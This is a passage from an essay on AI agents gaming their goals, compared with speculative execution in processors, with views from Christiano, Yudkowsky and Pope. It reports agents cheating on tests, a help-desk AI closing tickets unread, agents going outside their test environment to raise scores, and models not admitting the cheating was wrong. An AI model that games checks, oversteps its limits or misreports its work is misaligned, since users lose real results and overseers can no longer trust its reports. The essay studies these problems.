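In this invented case, the best limit on the AI's search is somewhere in the low thousands, and even there the AI often fails or cheats. The limit helps only because honest solutions are easier to find than loopholes. At the help desk, cheating was easier because the AI could simply close tickets without reading them, so a weaker search would probably have made it cheat more. Developers also rarely know beforehand how common honest solutions and loopholes are, and a company that limits its system's search will lose customers to one that doesn't.

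### Is goal-seeking the new speculation?

Christiano would say the root cause is the design itself. In a comment on Arbital's page, he wrote that people are unlikely to build systems that maximise something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He would rather build a system that doesn't maximise any explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that the systems Christiano had in mind, which act on people's approval, would probably maximise something too. The Qwen team's rule against certain commands shows that Christiano was too optimistic about what people would build, at least on a small scale.

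Pope doubts that training an AI for a goal gives it that goal. He says water is very good at finding the lowest point it can reach, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. Language models similarly predict text without seeming to want easier text. If agents are like this, much of the dangerous searching happens during training, when developers can inspect the tasks and repair the rewards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked less like water, because they went well outside their test to find a better score.

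Goal-seeking and speculative execution do share one important feature, in that customers pay for both. An agent is useful because it can finish a job in ways nobody spelled out, and cheating on the test is one of those ways. Few people would buy an AI that only followed written steps, even though it would avoid many of these problems, just as few would buy a processor that avoided Spectre by waiting for every value.

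But an agent can sometimes detect beforehand that copying the answer isn't what the user meant, whereas a processor can't detect a wrong prediction until the missing value arrives. The agent's ability is far from reliable. According to CyberScoop, fewer than half of the models that cheated in AISI's tests described the rule-breaking as wrong when users challenged them. Yet cheating didn't rise with capability in those tests, and Gray Swan's lowest measured rate was for one of OpenAI's newest models. If goal-seeking were the whole cause, the most capable agents should cheat the most. The evidence so far suggests that developers can remove much of the cheating while keeping the capability, which chipmakers haven't managed with speculation.
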